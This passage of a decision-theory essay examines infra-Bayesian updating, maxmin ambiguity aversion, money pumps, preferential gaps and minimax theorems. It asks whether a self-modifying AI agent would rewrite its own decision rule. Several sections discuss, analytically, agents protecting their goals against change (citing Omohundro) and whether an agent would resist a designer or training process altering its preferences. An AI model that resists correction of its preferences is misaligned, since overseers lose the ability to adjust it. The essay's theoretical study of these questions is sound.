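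Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel found a way to keep every prior. They began publishing their theory, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. It concerns agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits. An agent might believe that every even-numbered bit is zero and have no idea about the others. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are zero, and it judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst.

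Kosoy and Appel wanted such an agent to learn and still do what it would have planned at the start. Kosoy explained that the best worst-case policy may be a hedge that avoids doing too badly in any branch (any course events could take). An agent that updates each distribution and then forgets the other branches no longer considers the outcomes that made the hedge attractive.

Their remedy attaches two numbers to each prior. The weight, λ, records how probable the prior made the observations so far. The offset, b, stores the expected value of the plan in the branches that those observations have ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built a first working agent of this kind, give a simple version of the formula. Under a prior P, an option f has the value

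λ · E_P[f] + b

and the agent chooses the option whose lowest value across the set is highest. It starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 for every prior, which gives the ordinary maxmin rule. Suppose it is following a plan g and observes an event L. For each prior it then makes three changes:

- It multiplies the weight by P(L), the probability that the prior gave to the event.
- It replaces P by P conditioned on L, in the usual Bayesian way.
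- It adds λ · P(not L) · E_P[g | not L] to the offset, using the old weight.

After these changes, the value of f under each prior equals the value the agent would have calculated beforehand for the plan "do f if L happens, and otherwise follow g". The agent therefore ranks its options after the observation as it ranked the corresponding plans before it. If g was the best plan, continuing with g is still the best choice.

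In the fair-coin game, the agent has planned to accept either bet, the coin lands heads, and the bookmaker offers bet 1. Each prior gave heads on the fair coin probability ½, so each weight is now ½. The offset is half the value of bet 2, which the agent would have accepted after tails.

| Value in cents | Heads at 0.4 | Heads at 0.6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from bet 2 | +8 | −3 | |
| Bet 1, times its weight | −3 | +8 | |
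| Accept bet 1 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Reject bet 1 | +8 | −3 | −3 |

Accepting has a worst case of +5 cents and rejecting has a worst case of −3 cents, so the agent accepts as planned. Rejecting now looks riskier because it leaves bet 2 unhedged, and bet 2 does badly if the mystery coin favours heads.

The agent's ambiguity aversion still affects its choices whenever it has nothing to hedge with. If the bookmaker instead offers bet 1 after heads and nothing after tails, the offset is 0 under every prior. Accepting bet 1 then has a worst case of −3 cents and rejecting it is worth 0, so the agent rejects. It also rejects if there is no toss and bet 1 is the only offer it could ever have received, because the worst case of accepting is then −6 cents and rejecting is still worth 0.

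The offset depends on the plan, so the update will also keep an agent following a poor plan. If the agent had planned to reject both bets, its offset after heads would be 0 and it would reject bet 1, although accepting either bet was worth 5 cents more. The agent therefore has to find the best policy at the start.

An update of this kind leaves the values on an odd scale, since the weights are below 1 and the offsets differ from 0. The last step is therefore to renormalize. The agent subtracts one constant from the value of every option and divides the results by one positive number, chosen so that a certain utility of 0 is again worth 0 and a certain utility of 1 is worth 1. Since every option undergoes the same change, the ranking stays the same. In the example the agent subtracts −3 and divides by ½, so accepting goes from +5 to 16 cents and rejecting from −3 to 0. (The division fails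 only if nothing that happens after the observation could matter to the agent, in which case it has nothing left to decide.)

With a single prior, subtracting the offset and dividing by the weight leaves the expected value under the prior updated by Bayes' rule. With several priors, the agent must use the same offset and the same weight for all of them. If it subtracted each prior's own offset, it would lose the differences between the offsets, which contain the information about the hedge, so it would again value bet 1 at −6 cents and refuse it.

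Weights matter more when the evidence bears on the ambiguity itself, as it does in Hanany and Klibanoff's urn. Learning that the ball is not yellow is more likely if there are few yellow balls, so the prior with 30 red balls gets a weight of 70/120 and the prior with 50 gets 90/120. If yellow would have paid, the offset is 50 cents under the first prior and 30 cents under the second. Betting on red is then worth 30 + 50 = 80 cents under the first and 50 + 30 = 80 under the second. Betting on black is worth 40 + 50 = 90 cents under the first but 40 + 30 = 70 under the second, so the agent bets on red. If yellow would have paid nothing, both offsets are 0. Black is then worth 40 cents under both priors, while red is worth only 30 under the first, so the agent bets on black. In both cases the agent keeps to its plan without dropping a prior.

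This partly answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint, because the agent bases its view of the urn on the evidence alone and records its plan separately. Their other complaint, that the agent's choice depends on a prize it can no longer win, applies to this agent as much as to Hanany and Klibanoff's.

### Payoffs in worlds that did not happen

Because of that dependence, Elga and Gustafsson's proof that ambiguity aversion leads to preference reversals also doesn't apply to the agent. The proof assumes Learning Elimination, which says that payoffs in cases the agent has ruled out no longer affect its preferences. The policy-level agent violates this assumption. Suppose it holds fair-heads and can swap for mystery-heads after hearing whether the two coins match, with the charges left out. It hears that they differ, so fair-heads wins if the fair coin landed heads, and mystery-heads wins if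 the mystery coin did. If the coins had matched, either ticket would have won on heads, and this possibility adds an offset of 20 to 30 cents to the value of each ticket, depending on the prior. With the offset, keeping fair-heads is worth 50 cents under every prior, while swapping could be worth as little as 40. The agent keeps its ticket, so it prefers to win if the fair coin was the one that landed heads.

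If the agent instead starts with fair-tails and can swap it for mystery-tails, the same arithmetic shows that it keeps fair-tails when it learns that the coins differ. Given that news, fair-tails wins if the mystery coin landed heads. The news, the two possibilities and the prize are the same as before, yet the agent now bets on the other possibility. The only difference is what its ticket would have paid if the coins had matched. Elga and Gustafsson's proof requires that, after this news, the agent's preference between the tails tickets carry over to the heads tickets, which does not follow without Learning Elimination.

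Applying caution to whole policies protects an agent from sure losses, as long as it knows the game in advance. If one plan pays a cent more than another whatever happens, its lowest expected value is also a cent higher, so the agent never chooses the worse plan. No series of trades can therefore leave it a cent worse off in every case than if it had kept what it started with.

Elga and Gustafsson find Learning Elimination undemanding, and a policy-level agent does look odd in their lottery, since it may still care what its tickets would have paid on the 498 numbers it has ruled out. The fair-coin game has the same oddity. Suppose two agents with the same priors about the same mystery coin have each just been offered bet 1. The first would have been offered bet 2 if the fair coin had landed tails, and the second would have been offered nothing. The first accepts and the second declines, although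 they face exactly the same prospects from here on. If the mystery coin does lean toward tails, the first agent has just taken a bet with an expected loss of 6 cents, and the offsetting gain was available only if the fair coin had landed tails.

The agent knows that the toss came up heads, and it does not expect to collect on bet 2. It judges its decision by the whole policy that the decision belongs to. This is coherent, but it makes the agent rely on facts that can be hard to check. A bookmaker who only ever meant to sell bet 1 could claim that he had tossed a coin to choose between the two bets. A policy-level agent that believed him would accept a bet it would otherwise have refused, whereas a choice-by-choice agent would refuse it whatever he said about the toss.

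### Why obey an earlier self?

A critic can grant that the agent was right to make its plan and still ask why the plan should bind it now. The agent had to weigh both branches before the toss, but now it knows which one it is in, so its earlier concern for the other branch seems out of date. If its earlier and later judgments disagree, it isn't obvious that it should follow the earlier one, which it made with less information.

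Kosoy's favourite illustration is counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average, so before the toss any ordinary agent would want to be one that pays. After heads, though, paying only loses it $100. Even an agent with a single prior has a conflict here between its plan and its later choice, because its reward after tails depends on what it would do after heads. The maxmin agent has such a conflict even without a predictor, because its worst case depends on what it would do in both branches.

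Statisticians know a version of this dispute as the Gamma-minimax problem. The procedure that minimizes the worst expected loss before the data come in can differ from the one that minimizes it afterwards. Lim (2026) develops a theory of learning under ambiguity in which, as in the Bayesian case, the more informative of two experiments is also the more valuable. He uses the theory to explain this inconsistency and to argue for the conditional criterion, which applies the worst-case test after the data have arrived. Lim therefore favors evaluating choices one at a time, so not everyone who works on the problem accepts the case for evaluating whole policies.

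Kosoy has replied to the critic that the same question arises for ordinary Bayesians. Since priors are subjective, one can also ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, and some people deny that they should. But if the earlier self can make sure its descendants act optimally by its own standards, it needs them to be dynamically consistent with it. An agent with a single prior will have them update by Bayes' rule, and an agent with a set of priors will have them use the infra-Bayesian update.

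This shows what an agent would build if it could decide in advance how its later self will choose, and a self-modifying agent can. When the choice-by-choice agent rewrites itself before the toss, it can install a successor that will prefer to carry out the plan, so it does not have to persuade that successor to respect it. This does not show that a later self would be irrational to depart from the plan.

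Kosoy also allows for exceptions. An earlier self may have good reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self will have run computations whose results the earlier one could not foresee. Binding the later self too tightly would then be foolish. This exception does not apply to the fair-coin game, because the earlier self could foresee everything behind the later self's refusal.

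## The case that the agent would leave its attitude unchanged

A maxmin agent that wastes a cent to avoid hearing about two coins may still not rewrite itself. The loss might be too rare to matter, or the agent might plan ahead to avoid it. The agent might also value cautious choice for its own sake, or be indifferent between changing and staying the same.

### From a possible loss to a predicted rewrite

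Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. If so, capable agents that avoid dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Neither this theorem nor Savage's is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

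Money pumps come closer, but they need assumptions that a theorem does not, and philosophers mostly use them to show what rationality requires, not to predict what a machine will do. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the four axioms, Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation. On this view, the agent's chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant. That may be the right way to think about rationality, but an agent gains nothing by protecting itself against offers that nobody will make.

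To get from a money pump to a predicted rewrite, we need further premises:

- The agent expects to face the relevant series of choices, or something like it.
- It regards the result as a loss by its present standards.
- It can produce a successor that it ranks higher across all the situations it expects, including those where the old rule served it well.
- The improvement is worth more than the rewrite costs.

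Any of these can fail. Suppose the agent has a known probability q of facing the fair-coin game, in which it sees the toss before answering, and otherwise will face a single offer of bet 1. If it becomes an expected-utility maximizer that gives heads a probability of 0.5, it gains 5 cents in the game but could lose 6 on the single bet. The conversion has a worst-case value of

5q − 6(1 − q) = 11q − 6

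cents, which is positive only if q is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. If the agent expects the game less often than that, it would rather stay as it is than convert.

Conversion also gives the agent only limited protection, because money pumps are a rather elaborate kind of swindle. An expected-utility maximizer can still lose money to someone who lies to it about the mystery coin or quietly finds out which way the coin leans.

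But in the fair-coin game, the agent forgoes 5 cents by its own reckoning even though the bookmaker is not trying to exploit anyone. It does so because chance has shown it only one half of a hedge. The 55 percent threshold also applies to only one possible successor. Another could follow the maxmin rule with a single exception, accepting a bet if a fair coin picked it, and still refuse bet 1 when that is the only offer. This successor is worth 5q cents, so the agent prefers it to no change whenever q is above zero. Only the cost and risk of the rewrite could stop the agent from making it. The rarity of money pumps is therefore a better reason to expect small repairs than to expect none, though an agent that makes small repairs would keep most of its ambiguity aversion.

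### Planning around later choices

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi has defended ambiguity-averse agents without asking them to change. His *Dynamic Choice Under Ambiguity* (2011) formalizes consistent planning, in which an agent takes its own later choices as given. The agent starts with the last decisions it might face, works out what it would choose at each, and rules out the other options. It then moves back one step and compares only the plans that remain, continuing until it reaches the present. If it would be indifferent between options at a later decision, it assumes it will choose the one that looks best from the earlier point.

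Siniscalchi's main axiom, Sophistication, is weaker than dynamic consistency. The agent's later preferences may conflict with its present ones, but it must anticipate them. Removing an option it would not have chosen later therefore does not change how it values its situation now. The account works with any attitude to ambiguity and any rule for updating, so an agent can keep the maxmin rule, update every prior in the usual way, and never set out on a plan it will abandon.

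Foresight answers one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaints, that an ambiguity-averse agent can finish worse off whichever ball comes out of the urn. Elga and Gustafsson point out that Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted this themselves. Their remaining complaint was that the foresighted agent would pay to avoid information. In a 2009 reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi argued that ambiguity creates a trade-off between information and commitment. Information lets an agent make a better plan, but it can also change what the agent will want to do later. An agent that turns information down may be paying for commitment, which it values.

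The fair-heads ticket shows both effects. As before, the agent can keep the ticket and its charge without hearing whether the coins match, or it can hear this and then decide whether to swap the ticket for mystery-heads. This time it pays nothing extra to avoid the news.

| Value in cents, judged in advance | 1-cent charge | 12-cent charge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and hear nothing | 49 | 38 |
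| Hear the news and follow the best plan | 49.5 | 44 |
| Hear the news and choose afresh | 40 | 40 |

The best plan is still to swap only if the coins match, but the maxmin agent will swap whatever it hears. With a 1-cent charge, departing from the plan costs it 9.5 cents, while the news could be worth only half a cent, so it is better off not listening. With a 12-cent charge, the news would be worth 6 cents to an agent that followed the plan, and departing from the plan costs the maxmin agent only 4. It therefore listens, even though it knows that it will not choose as it now wishes. The agent avoids the news only when the news is worth less than the agent would lose by departing from the plan.

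Siniscalchi's reply makes the agent's behaviour easier to understand, but the agent still pays, as it does in Elga and Gustafsson's money pump. If commitment is worth something, the agent has a reason to look for a cheaper way to get it.

Consistent planning takes the agent's later preferences as given, which is reasonable for people, who can do little to change theirs. But an agent that can edit its own code can include a rewrite in its plan. Suppose the agent must pay another cent to avoid the news about its ticket with the 1-cent charge. If it stays as it is, its best option is to pay, which leaves it with 48 cents. If it installs a successor that will follow the best plan, it gets 49.5 cents, so it would pay up to 1.5 cents for the rewrite. A consistent planner would therefore modify itself if it had a reliable way to do so that costs less than that. Siniscalchi explains well how an ambiguity-averse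 agent can plan around its attitude, but gives no reason for the agent to keep that attitude when it could change it.

### Caring how the choice is made

So far, the agent has cared only about cents and used the maxmin rule to get them. Suppose it also wants its future actions to follow what choice-by-choice maxmin prescribes at the time. Each departure from the rule is as bad for it as losing k cents.

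In the fair-coin game, the maxmin rule requires the agent to refuse whichever bet it is offered after the toss. A successor that accepts the bet gains 5 cents but departs from the rule once, which the agent counts as a loss of k cents, so the agent values that successor at 5 − k. It values an unchanged agent at 0. If k is more than 5, the agent declines the rewrite even if it is free. Following the rule is then one of the agent's goals, so Omohundro's reasons for expecting a system to protect its goals are also reasons to expect this agent to keep its ambiguity aversion.

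The agent would still pay up to 5 cents to answer before the toss, because the maxmin rule recommends accepting at that point. So it would pay to avoid looking at the coin, yet turn down a free rewrite that would make the payment unnecessary. By the agent's own values this isn't a mistake, though it looks perverse to anyone who cares only about the money.

A preference of this kind needs a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, because the agent has to know which events count as its own actions. If only the choices made by its present code count, the agent could write a separate program to deal with the bookmaker and collect the 5 cents without breaking its rule. To rule this out, the agent must also care how its successors, and the programs it delegates to, make their choices. The more of these choices the preference covers, the better it protects the agent's attitude, and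 the more specific it becomes.

It is not absurd to care about how one makes decisions. A trustee may want to invest other people's savings prudently as well as make them money. Many of Ellsberg's respondents stuck to their choices after thinking about the axioms they had broken. But they were endorsing a preference between bets, perhaps only because they thought it a sensible way to pursue the prize. They did not say they would want their later selves to refuse a bet when they could see in advance that refusing would cost them money on average.

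A bigger problem is that adding a preference for following a rule would preserve any rule. An agent that wanted its future actions to come first in alphabetical order would keep choosing alphabetically, however bad the results. The argument therefore shows that a stable ambiguity-averse agent is possible, but not whether an agent that starts with the maxmin rule would have the extra preference. If we simply add that preference to the agent's description, we assume the result.

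Gustafsson discusses a related problem, in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but they may not be if we distinguish staying at home when the alternative is Rome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, because the second would be cowardly. However, if any difference could separate two outcomes, no pattern of choice would count as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is rational to care about cowardice, but it is much less clear that it is rational to care about having accepted a bet that the maxmin rule would refuse.

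Predicting what a machine will do, however, depends on whether it cares about the difference, and it can care without being entitled to. A designer could try to build the preference in. Without such an effort, or some sign that training produces the preference, we have no particular reason to expect it.

### No preference either way

The maxmin agent can always rank two options, but in some other theories ambiguity leaves an agent unable to do so. Elga and Gustafsson put the theories of Isaac Levi (1980) and Truman Bewley (1986) in this group. In Bewley's theory, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Levi's theory permits any option that is best under at least one prior, then narrows the choice with secondary tests.

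On Bewley's definition, the agent has no preference between bet 1 and no bet, because the bet is worth anywhere from −6 to +16 cents, depending on the prior. The agent isn't indifferent either. If it were, adding a cent to the bet's value would make the agent prefer the bet, but it still has no preference when the bet is worth between −5 and +17 cents. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. The agent does prefer taking both bets to taking neither, because together they are worth 10 cents under every prior.

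Such an agent may have no reason to rewrite itself. Before the toss in the fair-coin game, it prefers the plan of accepting either bet, which is worth 5 cents under every prior. After the toss, it has a preference gap between accepting and refusing, so it can accept as planned without acting against any preference. More generally, suppose the agent will carry out a plan that no other available plan beats under every prior. Then no successor can beat that plan under every prior either, so the agent has no strict preference for any rewrite.

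The usual objection is that preferential gaps also expose an agent to money pumps. Suppose the agent starts with no bet and has a preferential gap between that and bet 1, so it may take the bet. It may then pay a cent to cancel it, because it also has a gap between bet 1 and losing a cent for certain. If it does both, it ends up with no bet again and has lost a cent. But its preferences don't require it to cancel, so it could keep the bet instead.

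Gustafsson therefore constructs a money pump that is meant to force a loss. In terms of the mystery coin, the agent receives four offers in order and knows all of them in advance:

1. Pay 1 cent and leave without a bet.
2. Pay 2 cents and leave without a bet.
3. Take bet 1 on the usual terms.
4. Take bet 1 with a 1-cent surcharge.

If the agent declines all four offers, it keeps its money and has no bet. It reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might take the bet with the surcharge or decline, since it prefers neither option to the other. At the third offer, it accepts bet 1, because declining might lead to a worse version of that bet and cannot lead to anything it prefers. The second offer is then a choice between losing 2 cents and taking bet 1 at the third offer, and the agent might choose either. At the first offer, declining might therefore cost it 2 cents instead of 1, and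 cannot lead to anything it prefers to losing 1 cent. So it pays the cent, although it could have kept it by declining every offer.

The reasoning assumes that an agent should avoid a path that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better, even if the agent controls the outcome. It also assumes that each choice should depend only on the options still open. Thornley denies that capable agents must choose this way. They can follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent with this policy that has declined bet 1 on the usual terms will not then take it with a surcharge, and one that has declined to pay 1 cent will not pay 2. It can safely decline all four offers. The policy never requires it to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

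Gustafsson would reply that an option the agent turned down earlier is no longer available, so it should not affect what the agent does now. This objection may count against the policy as an account of rationality, but it does not show that an agent would find the policy hard to follow or want to abandon it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a general rule. Among the plans that are acceptable to it now, the agent picks one that was not previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent with preferential gaps can use this rule to avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains, without ever choosing against its preferences. The result holds for foresighted agents even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. But Petersen assumes throughout that the agent has precise beliefs, so the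 proofs do not directly cover gaps that come from a set of priors. The fair-coin game suggests that the approach can work for those gaps too, but it is only one example and does not prove the general case.

It is also disputed whether an agent that follows such a rule still has incomplete preferences in any useful sense. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its first step was still arbitrary. Petersen also proves that the rule closes no gaps in the agent's preferences among a fixed set of options, and only a limited number when unexpected options appear.

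A different challenge is that the agent might choose to complete its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete them. In their example, an agent has mushroom pizza, prefers pepperoni, and cannot compare either with anchovy. If it rejects every trade it does not clearly want, it will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and so miss a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If it committed in advance to accept both trades, it would get the pepperoni.

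Bewley's theory has a similar problem because it adds a rule of inertia, under which the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. This rule makes the agent refuse bet 1 and bet 2 when they are offered singly, as the maxmin agent does. It also makes the agent refuse both after the toss in the fair-coin game, for a total of 0. Since accepting is worth 5 cents under every prior, the agent strictly prefers to rewrite its inertia rule. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore needs no rewrite only if it can act on a plan without a clear preference at each step, and such an agent may show little of the caution we set out to preserve.

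In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that an agent that plans ahead will make at least the first pizza trade without committing itself, so it will not be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, and that an agent that does not plan ahead will never notice what it missed. Wentworth objects that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered, and Thornley answers that it can treat the first trade as a lottery over what might follow. An agent that prefers x to y will resist a change that reverses the preference, because its successor would choose y. More troublingly, Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for x, because a successor that always chose x would do nothing that the present agent disprefers.

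The same is true of the mystery coin. Suppose an agent with Bewley's preferences could become an expected-utility maximizer that uses one of its present priors. The agent prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected utility under every prior, so the successor would share all of its preferences. The agent would therefore have no objection to converting or to staying as it is. Its attitude might survive by default, but it would not resist a designer or a training process that filled the gaps in its preferences.

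Thornley mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that agents will often prefer to keep the gaps in their preferences, since filling them can lead to choices elsewhere that look bad by the agent's current preferences. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of the argument and had not yet read the long one. This problem can arise in the fair-coin game, where an agent that filled its gaps with a fixed preference for refusing both bets would lose 5 cents. Filling them with a single prior avoids that loss, so the agent has a reason to be careful about how it completes its preferences, but not to leave them incomplete.

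Thornley also considers training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, by penalizing it in many different environments for modifying those preferences. He says he would not want to rely on this. If it worked, the agent would keep the gaps in its preferences because it had acquired a goal of keeping them, and the same training could in principle protect the complete preferences of a maxmin agent.

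## Whether worst-case policies amount to expected-utility maximization

A maxmin agent that loses 5 cents by looking at the fair coin can avoid the loss by installing a successor that either chooses a whole policy by its worst case or maximizes expected utility under a well-chosen prior. In the games so far, both successors earn the same amount. If they always did, policy-level maxmin would be equivalent to expected-utility maximization, and it would be hard to say that the agent had kept its ambiguity aversion.

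In a 2014 online debate about the mystery coin, one participant argued that a maxmin agent that picks its strategy once, before observing anything, will pick a strategy that some expected-utility maximizer would also follow. On this view, the agent's characteristic refusals appear only because it updates its priors and then applies the maxmin rule again.

Another participant also blamed the updating, but thought that ambiguity aversion would remain after the updating was fixed. The participant imagined an agent that might face bet 1 alone or bet 2 alone. Alternatively, its world might split in two, so that one copy of the agent faces bet 1 and the other faces bet 2. The agent doesn't know at first which of these is true, but it works out the answer by calculation before it picks a policy. It then refuses the bet unless the world splits, in which case accepting in both copies earns 10 cents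 in total however the mystery coin lands.

We can check which expected-utility maximizers would act the same way in each world.

| World | What the maxmin agent does | Chance of heads at which an expected-utility maximizer can do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Only bet 1 | Refuses | 5/11 or less |
| Only bet 2 | Refuses | 6/11 or more |
| One bet in each copy | Accepts both | From 5/11 to 6/11 |

No single probability for the mystery coin fits the agent's behaviour in all three worlds, because it would have to be both below 5/11 and above 6/11. This is the same contradiction as Ellsberg's. But the participant who gave the example also conceded that anyone who knew which world the agent would face could design an expected-utility maximizer that does the same thing there. Because of a theorem from game theory, this concession covers a great deal.

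### The least favourable prior

The maxmin agent's problem can be modeled as a game against an opponent. The agent picks a plan, and then the opponent picks the prior in the set C that gives that plan the lowest expected utility. The most the agent can secure is the highest worst-case expected utility among its plans.

Now let the opponent go first. It picks a prior, and the agent answers with the plan that has the highest expected utility under that prior. The opponent's best move is the prior under which even the best plan is worth least, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. The agent can't do worse by going second, since it now knows what it is up against. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928 for games between two players, gives conditions under which it does no better either:

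max over π of min over P of E_P[u(π)] = min over P of max over π of E_P[u(π)]

Here π ranges over the agent's plans and P over the priors in C. For a problem with finitely many policies and outcomes, the theorem needs two conditions:

- The set of priors is convex and compact. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Compact means, in this setting, that it includes its own boundary, as the range from 0.4 to 0.6 does if both endpoints count.
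- The agent can randomize, so that a plan may be a lottery over complete policies with whatever odds the agent likes.

Requiring the set of priors to be convex does not change any plan's worst-case value. A plan's value under an average of two priors is the average of its values under each, which is never below the lower of the two. Randomizing matters more, as the example of Ellsberg's urns will show.

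Let v be the value on both sides of the equation, π* the best worst-case plan, and P* the least favourable prior. The plan π* is worth at least v under every prior in the set, including P*. Since P* is least favourable, no plan is worth more than v under it. So π* is worth exactly v under P*, and an expected-utility maximizer with that prior could choose it.

The fair-coin game shows this with numbers. For each prior, the table gives the plan with the highest expected value.

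| Chance of heads | Best plan | Expected value in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Accept only bet 2 | 8 |
| 0.45 | Accept only bet 2 | 5.25 |
| 0.50 | Accept either bet | 5 |
| 0.55 | Accept only bet 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.60 | Accept only bet 1 | 8 |

The lowest number in the last column is 5, which is also the most that the maxmin agent can guarantee. Any prior between 5/11 and 6/11 is least favourable, which here means that it leaves the agent with the least to gain from favouring one side of the coin. Under any of these priors, accepting either bet is a best plan. The prior of 0.48 that did well earlier lies in this range.

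### Raiffa's coin

In the fair-coin game the agent doesn't need to randomize, because the bookmaker's coin toss already does. Nobody tosses a coin in Ellsberg's urn problem, but in 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player who prefers the known urn could do better by tossing a coin himself. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes a version in which the known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. The player may bet on white, green or yellow.

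A bet on white wins 49 percent of the time. A bet on green might never win, and neither might a bet on yellow, so a maxmin player who can't randomize chooses white. But suppose the player tosses a fair coin and bets on green after heads and yellow after tails. If g is the share of green balls, the chance of winning is

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½,

whatever g is. The toss beats the bet on white by one percentage point for every possible mix of balls.

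Without the coin, the two sides of the minimax equation differ. The best guarantee is 49 percent, which the player gets by betting on white. But under the prior that puts the share of green at one half, the player can win 50 percent of the time, and under any other prior, either green or yellow wins more often than that. No prior therefore makes white the best bet, so a maxmin player who chooses it does what no expected-utility maximizer would do. Once the player can use the coin, both sides equal 50 percent.

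The hedge works only if the player is free to choose the colour, and Ellsberg noted that his own questions never offered a free choice of both colour and urn. The same limitation applies to the mystery coin. An agent that may take either bet can toss a fair coin to choose between them and expect 5 cents, but if the bookmaker sells only bet 1, the agent cannot hedge. Accepting bet 1 with probability a would give it a worst-case expected payoff of −6a cents.

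The player must also stick to the result of the toss. Suppose it comes up green. A player who makes each choice afresh now compares green, which might never win, with white, which wins 49 percent of the time, and goes back to white. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that such a player might keep tossing and end up betting on white after all. This is the same as the fair-coin reversal, except that the player tosses the coin. People may have no good remedy for it, but an agent that can edit its own code can make itself carry out the result. A theorem that assumes commitment therefore fits such an agent better than it fits us.

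In their experiment, Kuzmics and colleagues gave some subjects a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a fair coin and the experimenter would place the matching bet for them. The toss came after the draw, so it could not affect which ball was drawn. Other subjects could choose only among the three colours and could at most imagine a toss. Some subjects also watched short videos before choosing. One video showed that betting by the coin gave a 50 percent chance of winning for either colour of ball. The other showed that the chance of winning was unknown after either result of the toss. The first video corresponds to judging the plan as a whole, and the second to judging each choice after the toss.

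| Share betting on white | Three colours only | Coin toss also on offer |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% |
| First video only | 27% | 29% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

After both videos, most subjects who could have the toss carried out for them chose it, and most of those without that option bet on white. This is what one would expect of ambiguity-averse people who know they can't bind themselves. The evidence is suggestive at best. Each group had only 44 to 60 people, the change from 45 to 58 percent could easily be chance, and the researchers thought of comparing the two columns only after seeing the data. The 23 percent who bet on white when offered the toss chose an option that is worse whatever the urn contains, which no standard theory of ambiguity aversion allows.

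### Choosing as if by one prior

The minimax theorem concerns the best worst-case plan. A later result in statistics covers every sensible plan, however the agent chose it. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of procedures that minimize expected loss under some prior. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class, some procedure inside it does at least as well whatever the truth is. Results like this are called complete class theorems.

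A sharper version, called Pearce's lemma in game theory, holds for problems with finitely many possible states of the world. If a choice does not maximize expected utility under any prior, some randomized choice does strictly better in every state. The bet on white is one such choice. Refusing both bets in the fair-coin game is another, because accepting either is worth 5 cents more at every bias the coin could have.

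Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied Wald's theorem to ambiguity aversion. (Knightian uncertainty is another name for ambiguity.) Someone who decides in Wald's way chooses among whole procedures and randomizes where it helps. Their preferences may disagree with expected-utility theory, but their choices will always look like those of an expected-utility maximizer, even if they use Wald's minimax rule.

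Two agents can make the same choices despite having different preferences. In the fair-coin game, the maxmin agent prefers refusing both bets, for a guaranteed 0, to accepting only bet 1, which could be worth −3 cents. An expected-utility maximizer that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has the opposite preference. They still choose the same plan in the game, because both like accepting either bet best. Their choices differ only if that plan is unavailable. For example, if bet 2 is withdrawn, the maxmin agent refuses bet 1 and the expected-utility maximizer accepts it.

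Financial markets give a less contrived case. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) studies traders who can place limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell depending on the price. Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. In a simplified example, an asset will be worth either $1 or nothing, and the chance of $1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. At a price of either 45 or 55 cents, a maxmin trader won't buy, because the asset may be worth only 40 cents on average, and won't sell, because it may be worth 60.

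But suppose the trader can place an order before the price is known, when 45 and 55 cents are equally likely and the price gives no information about the asset's value. An order to buy at 45 and sell at 55 has an expected profit of 5 cents, since the asset's unknown value cancels out. The trader places the order, as many expected-utility maximizers would. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a more general result that allows for informative prices and risk-averse traders. Under some technical conditions, any limit order that an ambiguity-averse trader would choose might also be chosen by an expected-utility maximizer with the same utility function. If the trader's set of priors is closed and convex, the expected-utility maximizer's prior can come from that set.

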